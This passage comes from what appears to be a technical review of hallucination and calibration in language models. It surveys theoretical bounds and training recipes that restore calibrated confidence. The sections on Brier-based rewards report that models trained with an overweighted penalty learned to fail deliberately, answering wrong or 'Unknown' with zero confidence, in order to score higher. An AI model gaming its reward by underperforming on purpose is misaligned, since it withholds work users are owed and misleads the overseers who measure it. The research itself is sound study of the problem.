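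The original bound doesn't work for birthdays. With 364 false dates for each true one and ε at 1%, the third term is about 0.82, which is larger than any plausible singleton rate minus miscalibration, so the bound is negative. It works for facts with far more false alternatives, such as who ate what and where.

### Adding questions and "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues closed this gap and added prompts and abstentions. They use the model to classify responses as valid or false, accepting a response if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The test mixes true responses from the training distribution with random errors, half and half. If err_c is the classifier's error rate and |V| is the number of valid responses, the rate at which the model itself produces errors satisfies

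$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{c} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta,$$

where δ is the calibration gap at the threshold, which training on log-loss should keep small.

Suppose the classifier accepts 5% of the possible errors. The model gives each of them a probability above 1/|E|, so it produces them more than 5% of the time. Suppose the classifier also rejects true responses that make up 15% of the text. If δ is zero, the model also gives 15% of its probability to responses below the threshold. There are too few valid responses to account for much of that 15%, so nearly all of it goes to errors. The model's error rate is therefore at least about 20%, which is twice the classifier's error rate of 10%.

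For arbitrary facts, this leads to a bound based on the singleton rate, the fraction of facts that appear exactly once in training. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. The exact theorem subtracts a few terms from this bound, so with δ at zero it guarantees an error rate of at least 18% for 100 million training examples, but only about 8% for one million.

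These rates are averages over questions, weighted by how often each comes up in the training text. A model will rarely be wrong about Einstein's birthday, but it will be wrong about the birthdays of most people mentioned only in a single obituary. The calculation also assumes that a base model says "I don't know" only as often as its training text does, which is seldom, because people who write about a birthday usually know it.

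### Matching the text and matching the truth

Rearranging the bound shows how much calibration a model must give up to avoid these errors. To lower its error rate from 20% to 5%, a model needs a miscalibration δ of at least about 0.15. Kalai and colleagues point out that hallucination is not inevitable, because a system that answers from a fixed database and otherwise says "I don't know" makes no errors. But such a system is far from calibrated to ordinary text, and a developer who wants fewer false statements should expect and accept some loss of calibration.

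This kind of calibration means that the model's probabilities match how often statements appear in the text. Most of the studies of post-training instead measured whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A hypothetical example shows the difference. Three models answer 1,000 questions about people's birthdays, and each has learned the answer to 800 of them. In the training text, a question like this is always followed by a true date. The models differ only in how they respond to the other 200 questions.

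| Reply about the 200 unfamiliar people | False answers (share of all questions) | δ | ECE of the answers given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A date drawn evenly from all 365 | 19.9% | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 0% | 0.20 | 0 |
| One guessed date, always the same for each person | 19.9% | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The model that draws a random date is calibrated both to the text and to its own accuracy, since it gives each date a probability of 1/365 and is right once in 365 times. But a user who sees one reply almost always gets a false date with no warning. The abstaining model no longer matches the text, which never says "I don't know" here, but its confidence still matches its accuracy, because it gives 800 answers with full confidence and all of them are right. The guessing model matches neither the text nor its own accuracy, and it is wrong as often as the model that draws dates at random.

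Abstaining can also preserve calibration when a model's knowledge is partial. If a calibrated model declines to answer whenever its confidence is below 75%, this removes whole bins from the reliability diagram and leaves the others unchanged, so the remaining answers are still calibrated. This is guaranteed only if the decision to abstain depends on confidence alone.

Pretraining discourages a model from saying "I don't know". A model that spreads its guess evenly over all dates has a log-loss of 5.9 nats on each unfamiliar birthday. If it put 99% on "I don't know" and spread the remaining 1% over the dates, its loss would be 10.5 nats. Abstaining therefore has to come from the examples or rewards in post-training.

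Abstention also complicates measurement. If a researcher measured the abstaining model by answer frequency and graded every response as right or wrong, its ECE would be 0.20, the same as the guessing model's. A fair comparison has to leave abstentions out of the ECE and report how many there were.

Kalai and Vempala reprint OpenAI's calibration plots for GPT-4 to illustrate their theory. Their caption describes post-training as trading calibration for fewer hallucinations. They note that the plots measure calibration on a multiple-choice test, which differs from the kind in their theory. That caveat matters more than they suggest, because the theorem gives no reason for a model to become overconfident when it chooses among four listed options. A post-trained model could refuse to invent birthdays and still put 70% on option B when B is right 70% of the time. The theorem is even less of an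 excuse for the near-certain errors that Huang and colleagues counted, since those errors resemble the behaviour of the guessing model.

### Testing the theory on small models

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) controlled the singleton rate directly. They trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on true film facts, some repeated much more often than others. Each fact listed an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, so the share of false statements could stay far below 100% without breaking the bound. Miao and Kearns used the bound as a qualitative guide and did not check the inequality itself.

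They then made the models miscalibrated on purpose. Counting about 6% of the training examples twice halved the rate of false statements in some bigram models. They tested the same idea on four small transformers, fine-tuned on 10,000 invented biographies. In T5-small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut false statements by roughly 40% when the singleton rate was 28%. The model's accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, while a model trained without the repetition kept improving.

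The effect of repetition depended on its timing and on the model. In the two T5 models, repetition early in training made no difference to the final rate of false statements. In the two GPT-2 models, early repetition reduced that rate by 8–10% and late repetition increased it. These results are consistent with the bound because it only sets a minimum error rate, and a miscalibrated model can be well above it.

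The reduction is also less useful than it sounds. Miao and Kearns measured false statements in text that the models generated freely, and they warn that the models may come to favour the repeated facts. A model that mostly generates a few familiar biographies makes fewer false statements without having learned any more facts. Users would want a model to depart from its training text by abstaining, but the experiment did not train models to do that.

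Some departures from calibration make fabrication worse. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) studied differential privacy, a training method that adds noise to limit the influence of any single example. They fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles written after its pretraining data ended, then had it write articles on the same topics. An automatic checker found support for 37.7% of the model's claims about AI topics after ordinary training, but only 31.6% under the stricter of two privacy settings. On science topics, support fell from 56.1% to 53.5%.

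Private training had flattened the model's predictions, and Ramesh and colleagues think this moved probability onto wrong alternatives. Human annotators agreed only moderately with the checker on individual claims, but they too found more unsupported claims in the privately trained model's articles.

None of these studies tests the bound on a large base model. One difficulty is that Kalai and Vempala's measure of miscalibration requires adding up the probabilities of every wording of every statement. An auditor could estimate δ much more easily by comparing how often training passages and the model's own samples exceed the probability threshold.

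### Is calibration really the cause?

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, argue that any model that gives some probability to statements absent from its training data will almost certainly hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. For example, if at most one unseen statement in 10,000 can be true, there is a 99% chance that at least 99% of the probability a model gives to unseen statements falls on false ones. Calibration matters in their account because it forces a model to make unseen statements whenever the training text is incomplete. The guessing model in the table gained nothing by becoming miscalibrated because it still named dates it had never seen.

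Das and Srivastava's experiment is weaker than their proof. They trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews and found that the share of new sentences rose with the share that judges did not recognise as possible reviews. But a sentence that could not be a review is usually garbled, which is a different failure from a fluent false claim.

Their proof also relies on two of Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, that true statements are rare and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. The second assumption, called regularity, is the most questionable part of the theory. In this framework, a "fact" is a statement that the source of the training text can produce, so a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating if it made a true statement that isn't in Wikipedia. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that real facts overlap and often follow loose patterns. For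 example, a model could learn to predict the lunch of someone who eats the same thing every day.

They also concede that the theory doesn't explain invented references, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Most published articles appear many times in a web-scale corpus, in citations, indexes and authors' own pages, so their singleton rate should be low. They suggest the cause may be that models lack the capacity to store so many titles. If so, a developer could reduce invented references without giving up calibration.

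*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) argues that regularity leaves almost no room for a model to say anything new and true. The paper replaces regularity with a "frontier" of plausible candidates, each with a real chance of being true, surrounded by a much larger set of arbitrary falsehoods. On the frontier, a model produces an average of four false statements per discovery if each candidate has a 20% chance of being true, and one if each has a 50% chance.

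Under this assumption, the singleton rate that sets a minimum on false statements also limits how many discoveries a calibrated model can make. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained two families of open models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA sequences with given effects. Models made more discoveries when their training sets had more singletons, but this relationship weakened when repeated training increased calibration error. A discovery in these tests meant exactly reproducing a result published after the model's training data ended, so a valid formula nobody had yet reported would have counted as a failure.

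## Has any training recipe kept or restored calibrated output probabilities?

The theory of hallucination does not require a post-trained model to be overconfident, so a different training recipe might prevent overconfidence or repair it afterwards. A convincing repair would restore the base model's calibration on kinds of questions that the repair did not use, and a second research group would replicate the result. The simplest recipe, further training with log-loss on questions with known answers, also has the best evidence.

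### Log-loss on the right answers

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, started from four overconfident open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, three of them trained with DPO. They call the fourth, Vicuna, an RLHF model, but their appendix describes it as Llama 2 fine-tuned on about 125,000 user-shared conversations, which is SFT.

Xiao and colleagues' recipe, calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), trains the model on multiple-choice questions by minimising the log-loss of the correct letter. The training set had 3,000 questions from MMLU, MedMCQA (medical entrance exams) and OpenBookQA (elementary science). Training made five passes over them, using a memory-saving form of LoRA that needed only two GPUs. Despite the method's name, the loss has no explicit calibration term. Xiao and colleagues had designed one that penalises ECE,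 but it made little difference here, so they left it out.

They tested each model on new questions from the same mixture and on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions held out of training. The table gives the ECE of the chosen option, with a single fitted temperature for comparison.

| Model | Mixture, before | Mixture, temperature | Mixture, CFT | ARC, before | ARC, temperature | ARC, CFT |
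| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

CFT did almost no harm to performance. Accuracy rose by 1 to 4 percentage points on the mixture and by 2 to 9 on ARC-Challenge. When GPT-4 compared answers to general instructions, it picked the CFT model's over the original model's between 46% and 62% of the time.

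The comparison with temperature scaling is closer than it looks in the left half of the table. On ARC-Challenge, each method did better on two of the four models. On a version of ECE that scores the four letters separately, temperature scaling beat CFT on the mixture for all four models. Vicuna's accuracy on ARC-Challenge rose by more than its ECE fell, so its confidence may not have dropped.

The OLMo result on ARC-Challenge is doubtful. When Xiao and colleagues repeated the evaluation with 14 bins instead of 10, the ECE fell from 0.133 to 0.091 for the untouched model and from 0.116 to 0.027 for the temperature-scaled model, but rose from 0.023 to 0.057 for the CFT model. Four extra bins shouldn't change ECE that much, and here they also put temperature scaling ahead of CFT.

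ARC-Challenge is also a weak test of transfer, because it has lettered options like the training questions and covers school science similar to OpenBookQA's. Xiao and colleagues leave free-text answers to future work. Still, the figures for Tülu 3 are in the range of its base model, Llama 3.1 8B, which had an ECE of 0.066 on MMLU in tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the prompts and questions differ.

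### Is there an accuracy beyond which calibration is impossible?

Xiao and colleagues sort models into two regimes to explain when repairing calibration should not reduce accuracy. The threshold between the regimes is the accuracy of the most accurate model with an ECE of zero. A model below the threshold is "calibratable", meaning that it can become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy, while a "non-calibratable" model above it has to lose some. They place models that have just been through DPO or RLHF below the threshold because CFT improved their calibration without reducing accuracy.

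But a model can reach an ECE of zero without changing its answers, by always giving its overall accuracy as its confidence. It can also reach zero on the version of ECE that scores each letter separately. On all the questions where it chooses A, for example, it can set the four probabilities to the rates at which A, B, C and D were correct on those questions. The theorems assume that a model can represent any probabilities, and under that assumption the threshold is the highest accuracy any model can reach.

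A second recipe applied log-loss to the text of the questions as well as to the answers. Without any calibration penalty, this raised accuracy on the mixture to between 83% and 91%, with ECEs of 0.09 to 0.12. The penalty groups questions by the model's confidence, computes each group's accuracy and trains the model's confidence towards it. At the recommended weight, the ECE of three of the four models stayed within 0.002 of its value without the penalty, while their accuracy fell by 3 to 8 points. Only Vicuna became better calibrated, and its accuracy fell from 83% to 60%. With a weight almost twice as large, the ECE of the other three dropped below 0.04, but they answered only 42% to 49% of the questions correctly. When trained on the penalty alone, all four models guessed at random, which counts as perfect calibration under ECE.

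The accuracy gains from this second recipe are suspicious. Tülu 3 rose from 62% to 83% on the mixture even with the penalty, after training on 3,000 questions, yet on ARC-Challenge it did no better than with CFT. Xiao and colleagues credit knowledge learned from the question text. Repeated or near-identical questions in the training and test sets would explain the pattern more easily, and would also make CFT's results on the mixture look better than they should. The ARC-Challenge columns therefore deserve more weight, despite their faults.

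### Training a model on its own correct solutions

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, reached a similar recipe in a different way. They started with the post-trained Qwen3 4B, whose developers had used GRPO as the last step, and trained it further in three separate runs, using SFT, GRPO or DPO. Each run lasted 1,600 steps and used the same 35,000 examples from seven benchmark tasks.

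For maths and trivia, Xie, Liu and Yao sampled the model's own solutions to each problem and kept the first correct one as an SFT example, a procedure they call self-distillation. Training on these solutions raised the model's accuracy on GSM8K from 92.5% to 94.6%, whereas training on the solutions supplied with the benchmark, which are written in a different style, cut it to 83.1%.

They measured confidence in two ways. On the four tasks with fixed labels, such as multiple-choice questions, they divided the probability of the chosen label by the total probability of all valid labels. On maths and trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and took the probability of "Yes" relative to "No", much like P(True). The training data included examples of this self-check, with both right and wrong answers.

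The average ECE over the seven tasks was 0.163 for the original model, 0.034 after SFT, 0.135 after GRPO and 0.117 after DPO. SFT also improved discrimination, raising the average AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879, and had the highest average accuracy, 82.0%, compared with 78.2% for the original model.

The pattern is clearest for the least confident answers. This table sorts answers to CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice benchmark, into ten equal groups by confidence and shows the five lowest. Each cell gives average confidence, then the share of correct answers.

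| Group | Original | After SFT | After GRPO | After DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest tenth | 79%, 41% | 46%, 46% | 90%, 48% | 90%, 45% |
| Second | 99%, 52% | 61%, 61% | 100%, 54% | 100%, 62% |
| Third | 100%, 71% | 74%, 68% | 100%, 68% | 100%, 66% |
| Fourth | 100%, 66% | 83%, 84% | 100%, 81% | 100%, 77% |
| Fifth | 100%, 81% | 90%, 89% | 100%, 82% | 100%, 91% |

In the self-checks on trivia, training with a right-or-wrong reward pushed the probability of "Yes" close to 0 or 1. GRPO gave a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so the best policy was to say "Yes" whenever the answer was more likely right than wrong, and the GRPO model came close to doing this. In the less confident half of its answers, the probability of "Yes" was at most 1% in every group, although 14% to 44% of the answers were right, depending on the group. In the other half, the probability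 was at least 96%, and 67% to 96% of the answers were right. After SFT on the same verdicts, the probabilities rose gradually with accuracy.

The abstract of *Know When You're Wrong* overstates its results in claiming that GRPO and DPO degraded the reliability of confidence. The ECE fell in both runs, mostly because the models became more accurate, and only DPO lowered the average AUROC. The starting model had already lost its calibration, so the experiment is good evidence that SFT can repair such a model but little evidence of how the damage occurred. The DPO run was also at a disadvantage because the rejected response in each maths and trivia pair was an empty string, which teaches a model to answer but not which answers are wrong.

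A calibrated self-check gives developers more control over how often a system searches for information. Xie, Liu and Yao built a system that looks up documents only when the model's confidence in a trivia answer falls below a threshold. With the original model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a search only from 25% to 31%, because so few answers had intermediate confidence. With the SFT model, the share rose from 2% to 84%. At a threshold of 0.7, the system with the SFT model searched for 58% of questions and got 95% of the accuracy gain from searching every time.

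Xie, Liu and Yao trained on all seven of the tasks they tested, so their result does not show calibration on unfamiliar tasks. They also did not measure the base Qwen3 4B. Their result still supports CFT, because both recipes apply log-loss to correct answers after preference or reward training, and two unconnected groups found large drops in ECE. This is the closest to an independent replication among the recipes here. The argument from local loss optimality also predicts this result for questions like those in the training set.

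### Capping the margin in DPO

Huang and colleagues tried to prevent the damage instead. Their version of DPO stops rewarding the margin Δ between preferred and rejected responses once it reaches a ceiling:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln\sigma\bigl(\min(\beta\Delta,\; M)\bigr), \qquad M = 3.8\,e^{-H/\ln|V|}$$

Here H is the starting model's entropy on the prompt and |V| is the number of tokens in its vocabulary. When βΔ exceeds M, the pair no longer affects the weights. The ceiling is a little lower for prompts on which the starting model is uncertain. With a vocabulary of 32,000 and an entropy of 3 nats, it falls from 3.8 to about 2.8.

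Over a single pass through the preference data, the ceiling barely mattered. Near-certain errors fell by between 2% and 11%, depending on the starting model, and the ECE of the two Mistral models fell by 0.006 or less. Huang and colleagues expected this, because margins seldom reach the ceiling so early. The difference appeared in the ten-pass run on Mistral 7B:

| Passes | ECE, standard DPO | ECE, capped | Accuracy, standard DPO | Accuracy, capped |
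| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.282 | 0.279 | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| 5 | 0.354 | 0.298 | 45.8% | 47.5% |
| 10 | 0.410 | 0.363 | 42.9% | 47.6% |

After eight passes, the capped model made 1,559 near-certain errors, compared with 2,409 for standard DPO, which is the 35% reduction reported in the paper's abstract. The cap also kept MMLU accuracy at 62.7%, while standard DPO lowered it to 61.8%.

The cap did not keep the model calibrated. Huang and colleagues report an ECE of 0.097 for the base Mistral 7B, so the capped model ended with almost four times the base model's ECE, and its calibration was still getting worse. For a model that is overconfident at every level, accuracy plus ECE gives the average confidence. After ten passes that sum is 84% both with and without the cap, so the 0.047 difference in ECE equals the difference in accuracy. The cap seems to have protected what the model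 knew and reduced the most extreme errors without lowering its average confidence.

The ceiling is also looser than it looks because it applies to βΔ. At β = 0.1, the default in these experiments, a ceiling of 3.8 allows Δ to reach 38, so training could multiply the odds between two responses by e³⁸ before the ceiling took effect. By that point, the gradient of the standard DPO loss with respect to Δ has fallen to about 4% of its initial strength, so the ceiling removes only the weak gradient that remains. A tighter ceiling might do more for calibration, but it would also limit how much the model learns from the preferences.

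Results on other models were mixed. Capping reduced near-certain errors from 132 to 94 in a Llama 3.1 model whose only post-training was SFT, but made no difference to Qwen3 8B.

### Correcting the reward model

The repair by Leng and colleagues changes RLHF at its source, by removing the reward model's preference for high confidence numbers. They tried two versions. One fine-tunes the reward model on copies of the same response that differ only in the stated number, so that it learns to favour a high number on the better response of a pair and a low number on the worse one. The other leaves the reward model alone. It scores the response with the number removed, then adjusts the score:

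$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

Here r̂ is the score without the number, r̄ is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1.

On CommonsenseQA, with Llama 3 8B answering directly, the ECE of stated confidence was 0.173 after ordinary PPO, 0.121 with the retrained reward model and 0.046 with the adjusted score. Accuracy was 76% or 77% in all three cases. Scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn chat questions, were 8.00, 8.05 and 7.87 in the same order, so neither change did much harm to chat quality. A similar change to the DPO loss also lowered ECE.

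Discrimination hardly changed, with an AUROC between 0.56 and 0.58 in all three models. The adjusted score is linear in s, a weakness that helps to explain this. Any response expected to score above average earns the most with a stated confidence of 100%, and any other earns the most with 0%. A model that fully maximised the score would therefore state only 0% or 100%, much as the GRPO model's self-checks went to the extremes. Both versions also treat the preferred response as the correct one, although annotators can prefer an incorrect response.

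Leng and colleagues aimed to repair only stated confidence, and neither change brings the probability a model assigns to an answer back towards the chance that the answer is right.

### Borrowing the base model's confidence

A calibrated base model can be used to correct the post-trained model's confidence. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, use the base model to choose a temperature for the post-trained model without labeled answers. They report improving calibration by up to 15.08% on common benchmarks, including for GPT-4o.

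Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment (DACA) sets the post-trained model's temperature using only the questions on which it and the base model choose the same answer. For example, suppose the models agree on 80 of 100 questions, where the base model is 75% confident and right 75% of the time. On the other 20, the base model is 30% confident in its own answer, but the post-trained model gives a different answer that is right half the time. Matching the post-trained model's average confidence to the base model's 66% across all 100 questions would leave it underconfident, since it is right on 70%. Dropping the 20 questions removes the mismatch, because both models are right on 75% of the rest.

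Because DACA needs no labels, a developer could refit it for each new kind of question, which neither CFT nor self-distillation allows. But it has the usual limits of a single temperature, and it requires a suitable base model. It also fits its temperature on questions where the base and post-trained models agree, then applies it to questions where they disagree, which may be where post-training has introduced confident mistakes.

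*Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) raises a different objection, that matching final confidence ignores how post-training has changed the model's intermediate steps. Its method, Dual-Align, uses the base model as a reference for both the final confidence and the intermediate steps. Like DACA, it corrects a finished model without changing how the model is trained.

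### Changing fewer weights

LoRA is the one preventive measure with almost no drawback. In SFT runs by Zhu and colleagues, it largely stopped calibration from worsening, and accuracy on their test tasks generally stayed stable.

Using LoRA does not guarantee that a model stays calibrated, however. Xiao and colleagues used a version of it for CFT, and it lowered Tülu 3's ECE by 0.17 in five passes over a small set of questions. If a small set of added weights can repair calibration that quickly, it can presumably also damage it when the training signal rewards miscalibration. Zhu and colleagues' result may reflect how little their LoRA runs changed the model, in which case the runs could also have missed some of the benefit of post-training. None of their three tasks measures whether the model had become a good assistant.

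### Do released models use any of this?

All of these studies applied the repair to models that had already been released, so none is an example of a developer using it. The nine release reports that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked contain no calibration figures that could show a developer had done so.

Some released models are better calibrated than others. Xiao and colleagues left Meta's post-trained Llama 3.1 8B out of their experiments because it showed decent calibration in their tests, but Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.167 for the same model on MMLU. Xie, Liu and Yao described all five post-trained models they tested as having a high ECE before further training, but that description does not fit GLM-4 9B on the four tasks with fixed labels. Its ECEs on those tasks were 0.037, 0.025, 0.086 and 0.016, compared with 0.100 to 0.155 for Qwen3 30B, which had similar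 accuracy.

GLM-4 is therefore a better model to study for a recipe that preserves option probabilities than any of the models above, since its developers evidently trained it differently or stopped sooner. However, it was poorly calibrated when asked whether its own written answers were correct. On trivia questions, these yes/no self-checks had an ECE of 0.315, worse than Qwen3 4B's.

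## Can models be trained to state calibrated confidence?

Chatbot users and programs that act on a model's output see only its text, not the probabilities behind it, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out. A developer could therefore leave those probabilities overconfident and separately train the model to state a number that matches its chance of being right.

In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), Lin, Hilton and Evans fine-tuned GPT-3 to predict its confidence in an answer, using its measured accuracy as the target, according to *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025). This kind of supervised training needs a target confidence for every example, which a single answer doesn't supply because it is either right or wrong. Reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule needs only a right-or-wrong label for each answer.

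### Paying for an honest number

The model writes an answer and a confidence c between 0 and 1, and a checker marks the answer. The model then pays a Brier penalty of (1 − c)² if it is right and c² if it is wrong. Suppose it has a 60% chance of being right. If it states 0.9, it pays 0.01 when right and 0.81 when wrong, or 0.33 on average. If it states 0.6, it pays 0.16 or 0.36, which averages 0.24. When the true chance is p, the average cost is

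$$p(1-p) + (c-p)^2,$$

which is lowest at c = p.

Squaring the difference between c and the outcome matters. If the penalty were the absolute difference, a model that is right 60% of the time would get an average penalty of 0.48 for stating 0.6 and only 0.40 for stating 1, so training would push it towards claiming certainty.

### Why the reward must also cover correctness

A model trained only on the Brier penalty can get a perfect score by deliberately answering every question wrong and stating zero confidence. An answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected penalty of 0.24, even if the model states its confidence honestly.

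Damani and colleagues close the loophole by adding one point for a right answer. An honest model with a chance p of being right then earns, on average,

$$p - p(1-p) = p^2.$$

The expected score rises with p, so the best policy is to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true probability of being right. On the 60% question, this policy scores 0.36 on average, while the deliberate mistake still scores 0.

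If the penalty is weighted too heavily, the model can again score higher by failing on purpose. With a Brier penalty multiplied by k, a model that tries its best and honestly reports its chance p of being correct averages p − kp(1 − p), which is negative whenever p is below 1 − 1/k. A deliberate wrong answer with 0% stated confidence scores zero, so at k = 2 the model does better to fail on every question where its chance is under 50%. With a log-loss penalty of the same weight as the correctness point, failing on purpose is better below about 65%.

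Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, work out which rewards are safe when the rewards for right and wrong answers can both depend on the stated confidence. A safe reward must be a proper scoring rule, and it must never be lower for a right answer than for a wrong one at the same confidence. The Brier penalty alone breaks the second condition below 50%. At a stated 20%, the penalty is 0.64 for a right answer and 0.04 for a wrong one.

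They then trained the post-trained Qwen2.5 3B with different rewards to see whether it would learn to exploit the loophole. The table gives its accuracy afterwards on two sets of maths problems and a version of HotpotQA. HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one passage, and this version leaves out some passages, which makes some questions much harder.

| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, easy | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard |
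| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness only | 32% | 53% | 63% | 21% |
| Brier only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Correctness + Brier | 31% | 51% | 63% | 20% |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | 32% | 0% | 53% | 10% |
| Correctness + log-loss | 27% | 0% | 20% | 2% |

With the Brier term doubled, the model lost about half of its correct answers on hard HotpotQA questions but only a sixth on easy ones, as expected if it gave up on questions it was unlikely to get right. Some models ended up answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

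The theory does not predict every result. On hard BigMath problems, the model's chance of answering correctly was far below 50%, yet doubling the Brier term barely changed its accuracy. Tan and colleagues leave open when training will lead a model to exploit the loophole. A reward can also pass their test for safety and still train the model poorly. A mix of the Brier score and log-loss passes the test, but it left the model with 33% accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems instead of 53%.

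Safe rewards can also differ in whether they penalize overconfidence or underconfidence more. The Brier score gives the same penalty, 0.04, to a confidence that is 0.2 too high as to one that is 0.2 too low. Tan and colleagues constructed rewards that penalize one error more than the other. In three small models and on most of the question sets, training with these rewards usually shifted confidence toward the error that was penalized less. A developer who worries more about confident errors than needless doubt could choose a reward that penalizes overconfidence more. Training on correctness alone produced the most overconfident models.

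### How much the combined reward improved calibration

In their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5 7B with GRPO, without a KL penalty, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They had removed none, one or both of the relevant paragraphs from each question. A program marked an answer right only if it matched the expected string exactly.

They compared the combined reward with plain RLVR, which rewards only correctness. They also paired the RLVR model with a classifier, a second copy of Qwen2.5 7B trained on graded answers to predict whether an answer was right. The last two columns show averages over six other question sets, covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

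| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Correctness + Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The RLVR model's ECE on HotpotQA equals its error rate and its AUROC is exactly at chance, so it must have stated near-total certainty on almost every answer. Its ECE is lower than the base model's only because it answered correctly more often. The base model's stated confidence was also very poor, so the combined reward taught a skill that the model had not learned in pretraining.

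The trained model's Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.21, against 0.235 for a forecaster who always states 62.1% confidence. Its confidence scores are more informative than that constant forecast, but the improvement is smaller than the fall in ECE suggests.

The RLVR model already contained part of that information. The average probability of its answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly better than the trained model's stated confidence, although this measure's ECE was 0.36. The RLVR model's token probabilities therefore still differed between right and wrong answers when its written confidence no longer distinguished them. The same measure did worse elsewhere, with an AUROC of 0.60 on the six other sets and 0.52 for a model trained on mathematics.

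The combined-reward model also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before it stated a number, and this analysis, rather than the reward, could have caused the improvement. Damani and colleagues tested this by removing the analysis from that model and adding it to the RLVR model. Removing it raised the combined-reward model's ECE from 0.03 to 0.09, while adding it lowered the RLVR model's ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. Most of the gain therefore came from the reward. The analysis more than doubled the average response length, from 113 to 249 tokens.

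The reward worked less well on mathematics. The model trained with it had an ECE of 0.10, no better than the classifier's, and a worse AUROC, at 0.67 against 0.78. A short round of SFT beforehand, on 500 examples of written uncertainty analysis, raised the AUROC to 0.78 and lowered the ECE to 0.08. But the model given this SFT had an accuracy of 43.8% on unrelated question sets, lower than the base model's 47.8%. Damani and colleagues suspect that the SFT made the model forget other skills.

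Another difficulty is that GRPO learns only by comparing a model's responses to the same question. If the model states 95% in all of them, the comparison contains no evidence that 60% would have scored higher. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that the method learns only from the confidence values a model happens to produce. A model that starts out stating the same few high numbers may learn slowly or not at all. *RL-ARC* (2026) gives training more information by using confidence expressed during the reasoning as well as the final figure.

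### Confidence targets

A model can also act on its uncertainty by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for mistakes in every test question, along with a confidence target t, such as 75%. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points.

A model with a chance p of being right then expects to score

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

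by answering, which is positive only if p is greater than t. At a target of 75%, the penalty is 3 points. (The 2025 preprint prints 2, but the formula gives 3.) An answer with an 80% chance has an expected score of 0.2, and one with a 70% chance has an expected score of −0.2. At t = 0 the rule becomes ordinary right-or-wrong grading, under which guessing always pays.

Kalai and colleagues call a model behaviourally calibrated if it answers when its chance of being right exceeds the stated target and abstains otherwise. An auditor can test this by changing the target and counting correct answers, errors and abstentions. The model does not have to write a percentage, and the auditor can run the test without adding up the probabilities of different wordings of the same answer.

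The Brier reward is the confidence-target score, rescaled and averaged over all targets. If all the scores are multiplied by 1 − t, where t is the target, a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. If t is then drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and a model that states confidence c answers whenever t is below c, a right answer earns c − c²/2 on average and a wrong one loses c²/2. Doubling these gives 1 − (1 − c)² and −c², the rewards Damani and colleagues give for right and wrong answers. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives its training reward this way, and obtains other proper scoring rules by making some targets more likely than others.

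### How released models respond to a stated penalty

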